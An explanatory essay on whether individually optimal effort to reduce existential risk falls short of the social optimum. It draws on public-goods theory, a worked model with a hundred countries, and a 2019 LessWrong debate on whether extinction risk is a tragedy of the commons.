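# Whether individually optimal effort on existential risk reduction falls short of the socially optimal level

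## The question and the concepts it rests on

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Standard examples are nuclear war, an engineered pathogen and a large asteroid. Whoever works to lower such a risk gives up money, time or other opportunities, while everyone on Earth benefits from the added safety. In economic theory, people who each act for themselves tend to supply too little of a good like this. The question is whether this holds for existential risk reduction and, if so, how far individual effort falls short of the socially optimal level.

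Suppose a microbiologist is considering leaving her job for a year to work on the early detection of engineered pandemics. She would give up a year's salary and perhaps some standing in her field. If the work goes well, it lowers the chance of extinction by a minute amount. She alone bears the loss, but the benefit is spread over some eight billion living people, including her, and anyone born later. The year is worth it to her only if her own very slightly better chance of living on outweighs what she gives up. To judge whether it is worth it to everyone together, she would weigh the same loss against eight billion such improvements. The year can therefore easily be worth it to everyone together but not to her, even if she judges the risk correctly.

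### Risk, effort and the two optimal levels

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal losses, but only the crash is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can recover from it. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom judges probability by the best estimate available at the time. He therefore counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and physicists ruled that out only later.

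Effort means any sacrifice that lowers existential risk, including money, work, and holding back from a risky activity. For example, in a dry August, one villager might join the volunteer fire brigade while another goes without a bonfire. Each gives something up and makes the village safer. Garrett Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, makes the same distinction between pooling resources, as when people volunteer for military service, and constraining oneself, as when people limit pollution.

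The best level of effort depends on whose payoffs are counted. In a building of ten flats, a tenant who sweeps the shared stairs only for her own comfort stops when another ten minutes of sweeping is worth less to her than ten minutes of rest. That is her private optimum, the level of effort that maximises one actor's own expected payoff, given what others do. The social optimum is the level that maximises the summed expected payoff of everyone who counts. It is higher here because each extra ten minutes of sweeping benefits all ten households. The shortfall is the social optimum minus the private optimum.

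"Everyone who counts" can mean only living people, or their descendants as well. Bostrom points out that including future generations multiplies the harm of an existential disaster by a factor that depends on how much one discounts later benefits. "Selfish" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can describe the microbiologist when she decides alone and for herself, or all living people when they decide together for their own sake and ignore their descendants. A generation that was selfish in the second sense might still gladly pay her to do the work.

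The gap between one living person and all living people differs in kind, as well as in size, from the gap between the living and the unborn. Cullity illustrates this with climate change. Among nations that persist through time, it is a free-rider problem, since all of them end up worse off than if all had cut emissions. Among individuals it seems not to be one, because most of the harm falls on the young and on the poor of the future, while people who are old and rich today lose little. People not yet born can neither contribute nor bargain. Some remedies, such as a tax that everyone would vote for, can therefore help with the first gap but not the second.

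### The lighthouse and the pasture

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Julian Reiss's *Public Goods* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the usual examples of a factory that pollutes its neighbours' air and a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the orchard next door. Nearly all the benefit of the microbiologist's year is an externality, and so is nearly all the danger from a laboratory that handles a lethal virus carelessly.

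Economists sort goods by whether anybody can keep people from enjoying them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. These two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of good.

| | Use by one leaves less for others | Use by one leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| An owner can keep people out | Private good: rice, a home | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| Nobody can keep people out | Common-pool resource: fish stocks, an open pasture | Public good: national defence, a streetlight, a lighthouse |

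A public good is thus something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her doing so does not dim it for him. A lighthouse is a public good for the same reasons. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build one out of personal interest, since no one could make the passing ships pay. Essential Scholars (2023), in a chapter on the economist Ronald Coase, explains that ships therefore free-ride on one another's payments, and too few lighthouses are built, or none. Mill, and later Paul Samuelson, who formalised the theory in 1954, concluded that governments should supply such goods out of taxes.

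The lighthouse is a weaker textbook example of a public good than its fame suggests. Coase examined how Britain had actually paid for its lighthouses. As Reiss recounts, shipowners often paid light dues in port, at a rate per net ton per voyage. Nobody could hide the light from a ship that refused to pay, but a port could refuse it a berth. *Why consider the lighthouse a public good?*, an article in the *International Review of Law and Economics*, even argues that lighthouses were always both rivalrous and excludable. Technology and law can also move a good from one category to another. Broadcasters, for example, once couldn't stop anyone from tuning in, but now they can.

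Existential safety fits the definition of a public good better than a lighthouse does. Ships can be charged for a lighthouse when they reach port, but there is no comparable way to charge people for being protected from extinction, and one person's protection does not reduce another's. A bunker with room for a few hundred people is a partial exception. Its places are excludable and rival, and only the survival of the species, which it might secure, is a public good.

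Nobody can keep people from using the open pasture or the lighthouse, but the two differ in that grass one cow has eaten is gone for the next. Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" of 1968 describes such a pasture, where each herder gains from adding animals until the pasture is bare. *Free Riders*, an encyclopedia article, traces the overuse of grazing land and fishing banks to the same incentives that leave public goods without funding. Forum writers dispute whether existential risk deserves Hardin's label. The incentive to let others contribute comes from the feature that pasture and lighthouse share, which is that a person who contributes nothing still gets the good.

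### Free-riding and being pivotal

Free-riding is benefiting from others' contributions while contributing less oneself, as Sally does under Bob's streetlight. According to Cullity, it is tempting when what each person gets depends mainly on what others contribute, a person would probably lose more by contributing than she would gain, and her decision has little effect on anyone else's. She can then reason that if the others produce the good, she will have it anyway, and if they do not, her contribution will not be enough to produce it. This reasoning is sound for each person, but it can leave all of them worse off.

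In an example from Reiss, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one of them pays the whole bill, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and the station is not built.

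Now suppose that the station costs 80. Either of them would rather pay for it alone than go without. Each would still prefer that the other paid, but refusing is no longer best whatever the other does. The station is as much a public good as before, so whether self-interested people will supply a public good also depends on its cost and on how much each of them has at stake. Cullity makes a similar point about policing. A taxpayer among millions has an incentive to let the others fund the police, but in a place with no police the same person may find it worthwhile to join a local patrol.

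The patrol is worth joining because one more member makes a noticeable difference. A contribution is pivotal if the catastrophe would have happened without it. For example, a tenant who smells gas at night and calls the emergency line is pivotal if nobody else was awake. David Hume described the general pattern in 1739, in a passage that Cullity quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Billions of people could contribute to reducing existential risk, and the chance that any one of them is pivotal is usually tiny. But a pivotal contributor saves her own life along with others', so each person's private payoff from effort is small but not zero.

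### Bostrom's claim

The claim that effort on existential risk falls short goes back at least to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, where it takes up one sentence in a list of reasons why such risks are hard to handle. Bostrom writes that reductions in existential risk are global public goods and "may therefore be undersupplied by the market". He cites a book on global public goods for the classification and a welfare economics textbook for the undersupply.

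Later in the paper, Bostrom concludes that institutions would ideally let all people share the cost fairly. Failing that, he wants some system that provides the good in "something approaching optimal amounts", whoever pays. Much of the difficulty arises because the good is global. Mill could hand the lighthouse to the state, which can tax every shipowner, but no authority can tax every country. On this account, states face the same temptation as Bob and Sally. Bostrom adds that a ban on some destructive technology by most countries may improve safety little if less scrupulous ones go ahead with it. Strategic bargaining, he says, could also make it infeasible to pay every holdout to sign a treaty, even one that would leave every party better off.

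This argument applies an existing theory to a new case, which is reasonable because the two tests plainly fit. But Bostrom calculates neither a private nor a social optimum, so he cannot say how large the shortfall is, or whether some actor might be big enough to find the effort worthwhile for its own benefit, as Bob would with the cheaper station. His "may" is therefore appropriate. He also restricts the claim with "by the market", so he makes no prediction there about governments or charities.

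*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. The paper again describes risk reduction as a global public good, and adds that one can make a moral case for ranking it above every other such good. A higher value to humanity as a whole raises the socially optimal level of effort, but it gives a self-interested person no further reason to act, because most of the extra value goes to future people.

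A later page from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods*, puts the point more firmly. It describes many of the world's biggest challenges as cases in which no particular actor has the proper incentive and each prefers to free-ride. Its example is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that serves everyone's interest but has little money and weak enforcement. The example fits the theory well, but it cannot show that free-riding is the cause, since governments that thought the danger remote would also pay little.

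### Three questions that often run together

People who say the world underinvests in existential safety may mean that a self-interested actor would make no effort, that such an actor would make less than the socially optimal effort, or that the world currently spends too little.

Making less than the socially optimal effort is different from making no effort. Cullity distinguishes a group that never produces a public good from one that produces it inefficiently because some members contribute and others free ride. For example, a householder may put up one lamp at her own gate when the street needs ten, so her effort is positive but far too low. Zero effort is also not always a shortfall. If nobody could do anything about some cosmic hazard, the individually and socially optimal levels of effort would both be zero.

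Both questions are about incentives, so one can answer them by reasoning from costs, benefits and motives without knowing what anyone spends. Whether the world now spends too little is a factual question that depends on how large the risks are, what present efforts amount to, and how much safety an additional unit of money or work would produce.

We cannot infer what people actually do from incentives alone, because real people are not the self-interested actors of the theory. Reiss describes the standard laboratory test, in which each of ten students gets €10 and privately decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If all give everything, each leaves with €20. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Theory predicts that self-interested players give nothing. In practice, total contributions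 typically come to between 40% and 60% of the social optimum, and they decline when the game repeats, though never to zero. The theory is therefore right that contributions fall short of the optimum but wrong that they fall to zero. We can infer little about extinction from these percentages, because the stakes are a few euros and the players know exactly what a contribution returns.

Actual effort can also differ from the optimal level for reasons unrelated to free-riding. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He attributed this neglect to the fact that the technologies involved are new, the subject is speculative and interdisciplinary, and people dislike thinking about something so depressing. None of these is an incentive to free-ride. He also suspected that our collective fear of such disasters is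 badly calibrated because nobody has ever witnessed one. Even perfect altruists would put in the wrong amount of effort if their fear were badly calibrated.

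## How the two optimal levels are calculated

Calculating the private and social optimums requires four quantities: the chance of catastrophe if nobody does anything, the rate at which effort lowers that chance, the number of actors, and what each has to lose. The simplest model with all four assumes identical actors who decide at the same time, such as a hundred countries setting their budgets for pandemic defence. The same model covers restraint, because a country that holds back from a risky activity also gives up something, whether profit or convenience.

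### The private and the social condition

Let d be the probability of catastrophe when nobody makes any effort, and let E be the total that all actors spend. The risk that remains is

d · exp(−aE)

where exp is the exponential function and a measures how effective spending is. Under this formula every further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. If the first $69 billion halves a 10% risk, the next $69 billion halves it again. The first halving removes five percentage points and the second only two and a half, so returns diminish, and no sum brings the risk to zero.

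Each of the n actors values its own survival at v, in money. Its expected loss from the catastrophe is v · d · exp(−aE), and it also bears whatever it spends itself. One more dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by a · d · exp(−aE), and the payer values that reduction at v times as much. While this private marginal benefit is above one dollar, the actor gains by spending more. It stops when

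a · d · v · exp(−aE) = 1

which gives a total of E = ln(a·d·v)/a, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The social optimum differs in one respect. All n actors gain from the same dollar, so n·v takes the place of v:

a · d · n · v · exp(−aE) = 1

and the total is E = ln(a·d·n·v)/a. When both solutions are positive, the shortfall is the difference between them, ln(n)/a. Neither the initial risk nor the value of survival appears in it, because a larger d or v raises both optimal levels by the same amount.

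Substituting each solution into the risk formula gives a remaining risk of 1/(a·v) under private provision and 1/(a·n·v) at the social optimum, so the remaining risk is n times as high under private provision. These levels also don't depend on the initial risk d, because actors who face a higher initial risk spend more until they have reduced it to the same level.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, used the same structure for programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running. The chance that the system works depends on the sum of their efforts, as the strength of a city wall depends on the work of all its builders. He proves that such people always exert too little effort compared with the optimum. (Contributions that do not simply add up give different results.)

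In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh states that the marginal social benefit of effort to prevent extinction exceeds the marginal private benefit. He calls this gap the core reason why individuals underinvest in survival. His inequality gives the direction of the shortfall but not its size, which depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. The exponential formula is one assumption about how quickly they do.

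### A worked example

Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, 100 countries each value survival at $10 trillion, and a is 1 per $100 billion. The private total is then ln(10) × $100 billion, or about $230 billion, and the social total is ln(1,000) × $100 billion, or about $691 billion, so the shortfall is about $461 billion. These values were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but the economist Charles Jones and others calibrate such models to data.

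| Total spending | Risk left | Return on the next dollar to the country that pays | Return to all 100 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 | $1,000 |
| $230 billion | 1% | $1 | $100 |
| $461 billion | 0.1% | 10 cents | $10 |
| $691 billion | 0.01% | 1 cent | $1 |

At $230 billion, another dollar would be worth $100 to the world, but the country that paid it would only break even. Spending based on private incentives therefore stops there, at a third of the social optimum, and leaves a hundred times as much risk as the optimum would.

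How bad the shortfall is depends on how it is measured. Self-interested spending cuts the risk by nine tenths, which accounts for most of the achievable gain. The hundred countries together value survival at $1,000 trillion, so this spending lowers their expected loss from $100 trillion to $10 trillion. But the remaining $461 billion of spending would save them almost another $10 trillion.

Every country would be better off at the social optimum. If they split the spending equally, each country's spending plus expected loss is about $102 billion under private provision and about $8 billion at the social optimum. But a country that paid the additional $461 billion alone would reduce its own expected loss by only $99 billion. This is the same problem as Bob and Sally's radio station, except that the countries buy some safety, but too little.

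The social optimum of $691 billion is based only on what living actors would pay for their own survival. If counting people not yet born made the total stake a thousand times larger, the social optimum would double to about $1,382 billion, while the private optimum would stay at $230 billion.

### When the private optimum is zero

The first dollar a country spends returns a·d·v dollars to that country. If a·d·v is 1 or less, the country gains nothing on net from spending it, so its private optimum is a corner solution of zero. In the example, this applies to any actor with $1 trillion or less at stake.

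No individual comes near that threshold. Someone who valued her own life at $10 million would get back a thousandth of a cent from the first dollar she contributed, so she would contribute nothing if she were purely self-interested.

At a corner, where individually optimal effort is zero, the shortfall equals the socially optimal effort. This is less than ln(n)/a because effort cannot fall below zero. For example, a million actors with $1 billion each at stake have the same total as the hundred countries, $1,000 trillion. The formula gives a shortfall of $1,382 billion, but the actual shortfall is $691 billion. The risk stays at its initial 10%, a thousand times the socially optimal risk.

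If a·d·n·v is also 1 or less, the first dollar isn't worth spending even when everyone's benefits are counted. Both optimal levels are then zero, so there is no shortfall.

### Samuelson's condition and Olson's groups

The social condition is a special case of a rule that Paul Samuelson published in 1954. Under this rule, a public good is at its optimal level when the cost of the last unit equals the sum of what that unit is worth to each person. A buyer of a private good such as rice compares the price with what another bag is worth to him, but one unit of a public good serves everybody, so its value to each person is added up. In the example, the last dollar spent at the social optimum is worth one cent to each of a hundred countries.

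Samuelson set out the theory in two and a half pages, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009), and critics attacked the paper on various grounds before it entered the textbooks. The condition describes the best amount but does not show whether anyone has a reason to provide it.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the optimal amount of a collective good. He called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. In a latent group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone, so members acting in their own interest provide none of the good. The hundred countries are a privileged group, and the million smaller actors are a latent one.

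The model supports Olson's claim, but the effect depends on how the group grows. If 900 more countries join, each with $10 trillion of its own at stake, private spending stays at $230 billion because no country's calculation has changed, while the social optimum rises to $921 billion. Varian proves in general that adding more identical contributors raises the optimum but leaves the amount they provide unchanged. If the original hundred countries instead split into a thousand, each with $1 trillion at stake, the social optimum stays at $691 billion but private spending falls to zero. Political fragmentation can therefore widen the shortfall without changing the danger or the number of people exposed to it.

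### How one contribution displaces another

The private condition fixes total spending but not who pays. If 99 countries have already spent $200 billion, the hundredth wants to add $30 billion, but if they have spent $230 billion, it adds nothing. Each dollar the others spend reduces its own spending by one dollar.

Outside funding can also displace the countries' own spending. If a foundation gives $100 billion, the countries cut their spending from $230 billion to $130 billion, and the risk stays at 1%. The gift lowers the risk only if it exceeds $230 billion, at which point the countries spend nothing. Where self-interested actors would have contributed nothing anyway, every dollar of the gift reduces the risk. An outside donor therefore does the most good per dollar where private incentives are weakest.

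The classic treatment of displacement is Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). People in their model divide their wealth between their own consumption and a public good. The main result is that a small transfer of wealth among contributors leaves the total amount of the good unchanged. Suppose Ann gives 40 to a laboratory and Ben gives 20. If a government moves 10 from Ann to Ben, each gives 30. Both consume as much as before, and the laboratory still gets 60.

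Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that this result holds only if the transfer stays among contributors and does not turn any of them into a non-contributor. If the government took 50 from Ann, she could not fully offset it by giving less, because she was giving only 40. The same logic applies to taxes that pay for the good. A tax of 10 on Ann that goes to the laboratory replaces 10 of her gift, but a tax on someone who gave nothing adds to the total.

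Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also show, under very weak assumptions, that there is only one equilibrium, meaning one set of contributions that nobody wants to change given what the others contribute. Contributors therefore can't escape underprovision by coordinating on a better equilibrium. In *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992), they published an improved proof that the equilibrium is unique.

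Displacement is less complete in their model than in the worked example when the money comes from outside. A gift to the laboratory from abroad makes Ann and Ben better off. People who are better off generally want more of both the public good and consumption, so Ann and Ben cut their own gifts by less than the foreign gift. In the worked example v does not rise with wealth, so the countries keep the whole saving. Barbieri and Malueg extend the 1986 model to contributors who don't know one another's circumstances, and find that displacement can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one, so exact displacement is a poor forecast, though still useful as a benchmark.

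### Unequal stakes

Real countries differ in how much they value survival. Suppose one large country values it at $20 trillion, and the other 99 share the remaining $980 trillion equally. The large country wants total spending of about $300 billion, which would leave a risk of 0.5%. At that level, another dollar of spending would return less than 50 cents to any of the other countries, so they contribute nothing and the large country pays the full amount.

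Private spending depends only on the largest stake, while the social optimum depends on the sum of all stakes, regardless of how many countries hold them. If the country with the most to lose has a share s of the total, the shortfall is ln(1/s)/a, as long as that country contributes at all. Here s is 2%, so the shortfall is $391 billion. If s were 50%, the shortfall would be only $69 billion and the risk would be twice the socially optimal level.

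Varian shows that when actors differ in costs as well as stakes, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays, even if another could reduce the risk for less. Suppose Y can buy for $1 the same risk reduction that costs X $1.50, but X has $20 trillion at stake and Y only $10 trillion. X has the higher ratio and pays for all the risk reduction, although Y could provide it for a third less.

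The order of decisions also matters. Suppose two countries have $12 trillion and $10 trillion at stake. If they decide simultaneously, the first pays about $248 billion and the second nothing. If the first can publicly commit to spending nothing before the second decides, the second will pay $230 billion out of self-interest. The first saves its money, but the risk is 1% instead of 0.83%. In this example, the country that moves first would contribute only if its stake were nearly five times the other's. Varian proves that sequential decisions never produce more of a public good than simultaneous ones, and can produce less.

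In a laboratory test in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), pairs of players who contributed in turn provided less overall than pairs who contributed at the same time. But players who went second sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, and players who went first therefore gave more than they otherwise would have. A country would lose more than a laboratory player by punishing in this way, because it would raise its own risk of extinction.

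The prediction that a single actor pays for everything fits the behavior of ordinary donors poorly. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the pure public-good model the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. He concluded that the model "fails to confirm even the broadest empirical observations about charity" and that it must include other motives for giving. His objection weakens the prediction that one actor pays for everything more than it weakens the prediction that the total is too low, since extra donors can raise the total without bringing it to the optimum.

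### Which assumptions carry the result

The shortfall depends on three assumptions: effort lowers the risk, its returns diminish, and the actor ignores the value of others' survival.

If effort did not help, *a* would be zero and so would both optimal levels. Leigh distinguishes effort that restrains the growth of dangerous capabilities, such as the means to engineer a pathogen, from effort that strengthens defences, such as disease surveillance. The model combines both in *a*, so it can't show which kind self-interested people neglect more.

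*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) justifies diminishing returns for computer security on the ground that no available measure can prevent every attack. The same is plausible for pandemics. Without diminishing returns, the shortfall can vanish. Suppose every $50 billion removed one percentage point of the 10% risk until none was left. Each dollar would return $2 to any country that paid it. The private and social optimum would both be $500 billion, and the countries would disagree only about who should pay. If each percentage point cost $200 billion instead, a dollar would return 50 cents to the country that paid it and $50 to the world. Private spending would be zero, and the social optimum would be $2,000 billion.

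Diminishing returns alone are enough to show that there is a shortfall, but its size also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The exponential formula is optimistic because it assumes that another $69 billion will always halve the risk. If the remaining risk is instead 10% divided by (1 + E/$100 billion), each halving costs more than the one before. The first dollar is as productive as before, and private spending is similar, at about $216 billion. But the social optimum rises to about $3,060 billion, which is fourteen times private spending, compared with three times under the exponential formula. Private spending now leaves ten times the socially optimal risk, compared with a hundred times under the exponential formula.

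The difference between v and n·v comes from assuming that each actor ignores the value of others' survival. A country that valued every other country's survival as much as its own would voluntarily apply the social condition. If it valued their survival, but less than its own, its optimum would fall between the individual and social optima.

### Rising costs

So far every unit of effort has cost a dollar, no matter how much the actor has already done. In practice a country uses its cheapest measures first. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that security measures get increasingly costly as they become more effective. Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price (2017) make a similar change to the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian because they think rising costs fit goods that people provide individually, such as neighbourhood amenities.

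When costs rise with effort, effort and money have to be counted separately, so let one unit of effort be what a dollar bought before. Suppose that a country's first unit costs almost nothing and that the price rises in proportion to the units it has already done, reaching $1 after 2.3 billion. In the example with equal stakes, a country that considers only its own benefit then does 2.3 billion units. The total across all countries is 230 billion units, which leaves a risk of 1%, as before. At the social optimum, each country does about 6 billion units, at a final price of $2.59 per unit. The total is then 596 billion units, which leaves a risk of 0.026%.

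The shortfall shrinks from 461 billion units to 366 billion. Private provision now leaves 39 times the socially optimal risk, down from 100 times, because extra safety has become more expensive for everyone.

Rising costs also mean that the country with the largest stake no longer does everything, because its own effort soon becomes expensive while the others still have cheap measures available. With the costs assumed here, each country's effort is proportional to its stake. The corner solution disappears because the first unit of effort is nearly free, so even an actor with a tiny stake does something, though very little. If the first unit cost a full dollar, actors with small stakes would again do nothing, however costs rose afterwards.

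Displacement becomes partial. If a foundation adds one unit of effort, each of the hundred countries cuts its own by less than a hundredth of a unit. Together they cut about 0.7 units, so total effort rises by about 0.3, whereas with constant costs it would not rise at all.

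## Whether it matters what the negative payoff is made of

Protecting others can have a negative expected payoff for a self-interested person in two ways. It may offer her a very small chance of an enormous gain, or a certain gain that is smaller than what she gives up. In 2019, participants on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, disagreed about whether this difference matters.

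### The exchange on LessWrong

In February 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger published a short post on the forum, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* [sic], using "X-risk" to mean existential risk. Krueger argues that everyone benefits from a lower chance that everyone dies, but people value their own safety above a random stranger's, so they don't automatically have the right incentive to protect the safety they share.

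Most of the objections concerned the label "tragedy of the commons". One commenter thought the term requires a personal incentive to defect, which seemed to be missing here unless developers were racing and safety took extra time. A reply argued that if reducing the risk requires any sacrifice, people have a reason to do too little, since to some people everyone dying is not much worse than dying themselves. The hundred-country model gives the same result.

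Another commenter made a more interesting objection. If one person puts disproportionate effort into preventing extinction while others do little, and she succeeds, she is still far better off than if she had done nothing. On many calculations, her effort also leaves her better off in expectation. But in most standard tragedies of the commons, a responsible person surrounded by irresponsible ones loses even if the stewardship works. The commenter allowed that both situations might involve free-riding.

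Someone replied that the distinction exists but does not seem important. They argued that disproportionate effort against extinction also has a negative expected payoff for the person who makes it, and that the level of effort best for her is still below the level best for everyone. They asked why it matters that the payoff in the extinction case is the sum of a positive term and a large negative one, while in the overgrazing case it is "a negative term plus a different negative term".

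### Long odds and small shares

Let p be the probability that an effort is pivotal, v what the person herself gains if it is, and c what she gives up to make the effort. Her expected payoff is p·v − c, so she gains by making the effort only if p·v is greater than c.

A year of work against extinction might cost someone $50,000 in lost income and have a one in a billion chance of preventing it. If she values her own survival at $10 million, her expected gain is a billionth of that, or one cent, so she expects to lose $49,999.99. If all eight billion living people value their survival as she does, their expected gains add up to about $80 million, or $1,600 for every dollar the work costs.

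Suppose a herder could earn another $1,000 by putting one more animal on a pasture he shares with 99 others. If he refrains, he saves grass worth $50,000 to the group, and his share is $500. He therefore loses $500 by holding back, even if his restraint is certain to save the grass, while the group gains $49,000. If his restraint has only an even chance of saving the grass, he expects to lose $750.

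In the extinction case, v is far above c, but p is so small that p·v is far below c. In the pasture case, v is already below c, so p·v must be below c too, because a probability cannot exceed one.

| | Work against extinction | Restraint on the pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the person (c) | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Personal gain if it succeeds (v) | $10 million | $500 |
| Everyone's gain if it succeeds | $80,000 trillion | $50,000 |
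| Worth it for everyone together if the chance of success is above | about 1 in 1.6 trillion | 2% |
| Worth it for the person if the chance of success is above | 0.5% | no chance is high enough |

Private and social interests conflict when the chance of success is high enough to make the effort worthwhile for everyone together but not for the person making it. For the work against extinction, they conflict when that chance is between about one in 1.6 trillion and one in 200. For the herder, they conflict whenever it is above 2%, even if success is certain.

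### Whether the pasture has two negative terms

The reply's description of overgrazing is correct if one splits the payoff by outcome. The herder has an even chance of saving the grass, and he loses $500 if he succeeds and $1,000 if he fails. Weighted by probability, these losses contribute −$250 and −$500, so both terms are negative. Splitting the payoff of the extinction work in the same way gives a gain of about one cent from success and a loss of about $50,000 from failure.

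One can also divide each payoff into a benefit and a cost. The herder then has an expected benefit of $250 and a cost of $1,000, while the extinction worker has an expected benefit of one cent and a cost of $50,000. Each payoff now has one positive and one negative term. The number of negative terms therefore depends on how the payoff is divided, so it can't be what separates the two cases. They differ in whether success would repay the person for the effort, which is the same however the payoff is divided.

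A herder who holds back loses the income from his extra animal and also suffers as others wear out the pasture. The damage from their grazing is part of his situation and not a negative term in the payoff from restraint, because he would suffer it whether he held back or not. Similarly, the danger that remains after someone has worked against extinction is not part of the payoff from her work.

Not all pastures fit the example either, because it assumes that damage is gradual, with each animal removing a little grass. Suppose instead that the pasture is close to collapse, that collapse would cost each herder $30,000, and that one herder's restraint has a 1% chance of preventing it. His expected benefit from restraint is $300 and his cost is still $1,000, so he adds the animal. But he would be $29,000 better off if his restraint did prevent the collapse, and he would hold back if the chance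 of that were above about 3.3%. Work to prevent extinction has the same structure.

Some ways of reducing existential risk have the structure of the original pasture. One commenter in the thread gave the example of a government that uses taxes to build shelters for a chosen few, who would carry on the species after a cataclysm. Most taxpayers would die even if the shelters worked as planned, so their v is zero, and no chance of success could make the tax worth paying for their own sake. (A taxpayer who cares whether humanity continues has something to gain, but she is not self-interested in the sense used here.)

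The same commenter considered government-funded work on giving AI systems the right values. If the work succeeded but those values conflicted with a taxpayer's interests, she might be worse off than without it. Her v would then be negative, so she would both pay for the work and be harmed by its success. However her payoff is divided, it has two negative terms, and the example concerns existential risk reduction rather than a pasture.

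### What the sum settles and what it leaves open

The reply is right that a self-interested person who cares only about expected value should consider just the total. If two efforts both have an expected payoff of −$500, she has the same reason to refuse each, whether the loss comes from a low chance of success or from a small share of the benefit.

But the reply also conflates the claim that a large effort would have a negative payoff for the person who makes it with the claim that the private optimum is below the social optimum. Neither claim implies the other. The best amount of effort for an actor depends on the return from one more unit, while the payoff of a large effort is the sum of the returns on all its units, from the most valuable to the least.

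In the worked example with a hundred countries, the payoff can be positive even when there is still a shortfall. Each country values its survival at $10 trillion and faces a 10% risk, so its expected loss is $1 trillion if nobody does anything. Suppose one country pays for the entire social optimum of $691 billion and the other 99 spend nothing. The paying country's expected loss falls to $1 billion, which leaves it about $308 billion better off. But it would be $670 billion better off if it stopped at $230 billion.

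The commenter who stressed the rewards of disproportionate effort is right about this country's payoff. The country would gain by protecting the whole world at its own expense, even if every other country did nothing. But it would gain more by protecting the world less, so its individually optimal effort still falls short of the social optimum. Others would have received 99% of the reduction in expected loss that it forgoes by stopping early.

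Conversely, a negative payoff does not show a shortfall. Suppose the year of work against extinction had only a one in ten trillion chance of being pivotal. The expected benefit to all eight billion people together would be $8,000, which is less than the $50,000 cost. The worker would refuse, and that would also be the socially optimal choice.

A negative payoff for a large effort also doesn't show that the private optimum is zero. If the one country spent $2 trillion, it would lose about $1 trillion on balance, because its expected loss was only $1 trillion to begin with, but the first $230 billion would still be well spent.

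### Which resource people share

Other participants in the thread disagreed about whether existential risk involves a shared resource that can be used up, like the herders' pasture. One commenter compared it to deciding whether to build a lighthouse, because one person's safety takes nothing from another's. Someone replied that the resource is risky behaviour, not safety, because if one person takes more risks, others must take fewer or the total will exceed what society finds acceptable. A third view was that the resource is existence, which is neither rival nor excludable, although money for projects that protect it is both.

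These descriptions are compatible because they apply to different things. Survival is a public good for the reasons given earlier. Permission to take risks can be a common-pool resource, but only if somebody limits the total. Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that a pathogen escapes and ends humanity, and each high-risk laboratory adds one in 100,000. Ten laboratories use up the allowance, so an eleventh can open only if another closes. Without the limit, the eleventh would open and the danger would rise. This differs from grazing, where a cow uses up grass whether or not there is a limit.

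The dispute over rivalry affects the comparison of p, v and c, though nobody in the thread made the connection. Grass is rival, so the herders divide the $50,000 that one of them saves, and each share shrinks as the group grows. With ten herders, each would get $5,000, and restraint would be worthwhile for a herder if its chance of success were above 20%. With fifty, each would get $1,000, and the herder who held back could at best break even. The herder in the example loses even when he succeeds, but only because more than fifty people use the pasture. Survival is not rival, so v stays at $10 million however many others survive. If the world's population doubled, the worker's expected gain would still be one cent, while everyone's combined gain would double to $160 million.

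It might seem that restraint always resembles the herder's problem and work always resembles the lighthouse, but this is not so. Suppose a scientist would earn $200,000 from an experiment that has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. By refraining, he would lower his own expected loss by $10 and everyone's by $80 billion. He goes ahead if he considers only himself, but he would refrain if the danger were above 2%. His effort consists of holding back, yet success would be worth far more to him than it cost. (Competitors who all lose if any of them causes a disaster are in a similar position.)

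Pastures need upkeep as well as limits on grazing. A herder who mends a shared well contributes effort, as a lighthouse builder does. According to *The Banality of the Commons* (2018), the idea that people overuse a commons and neglect its upkeep is much older than Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay. Hardin admitted that some would call his point a platitude, but he believed people recognised it only in special cases.

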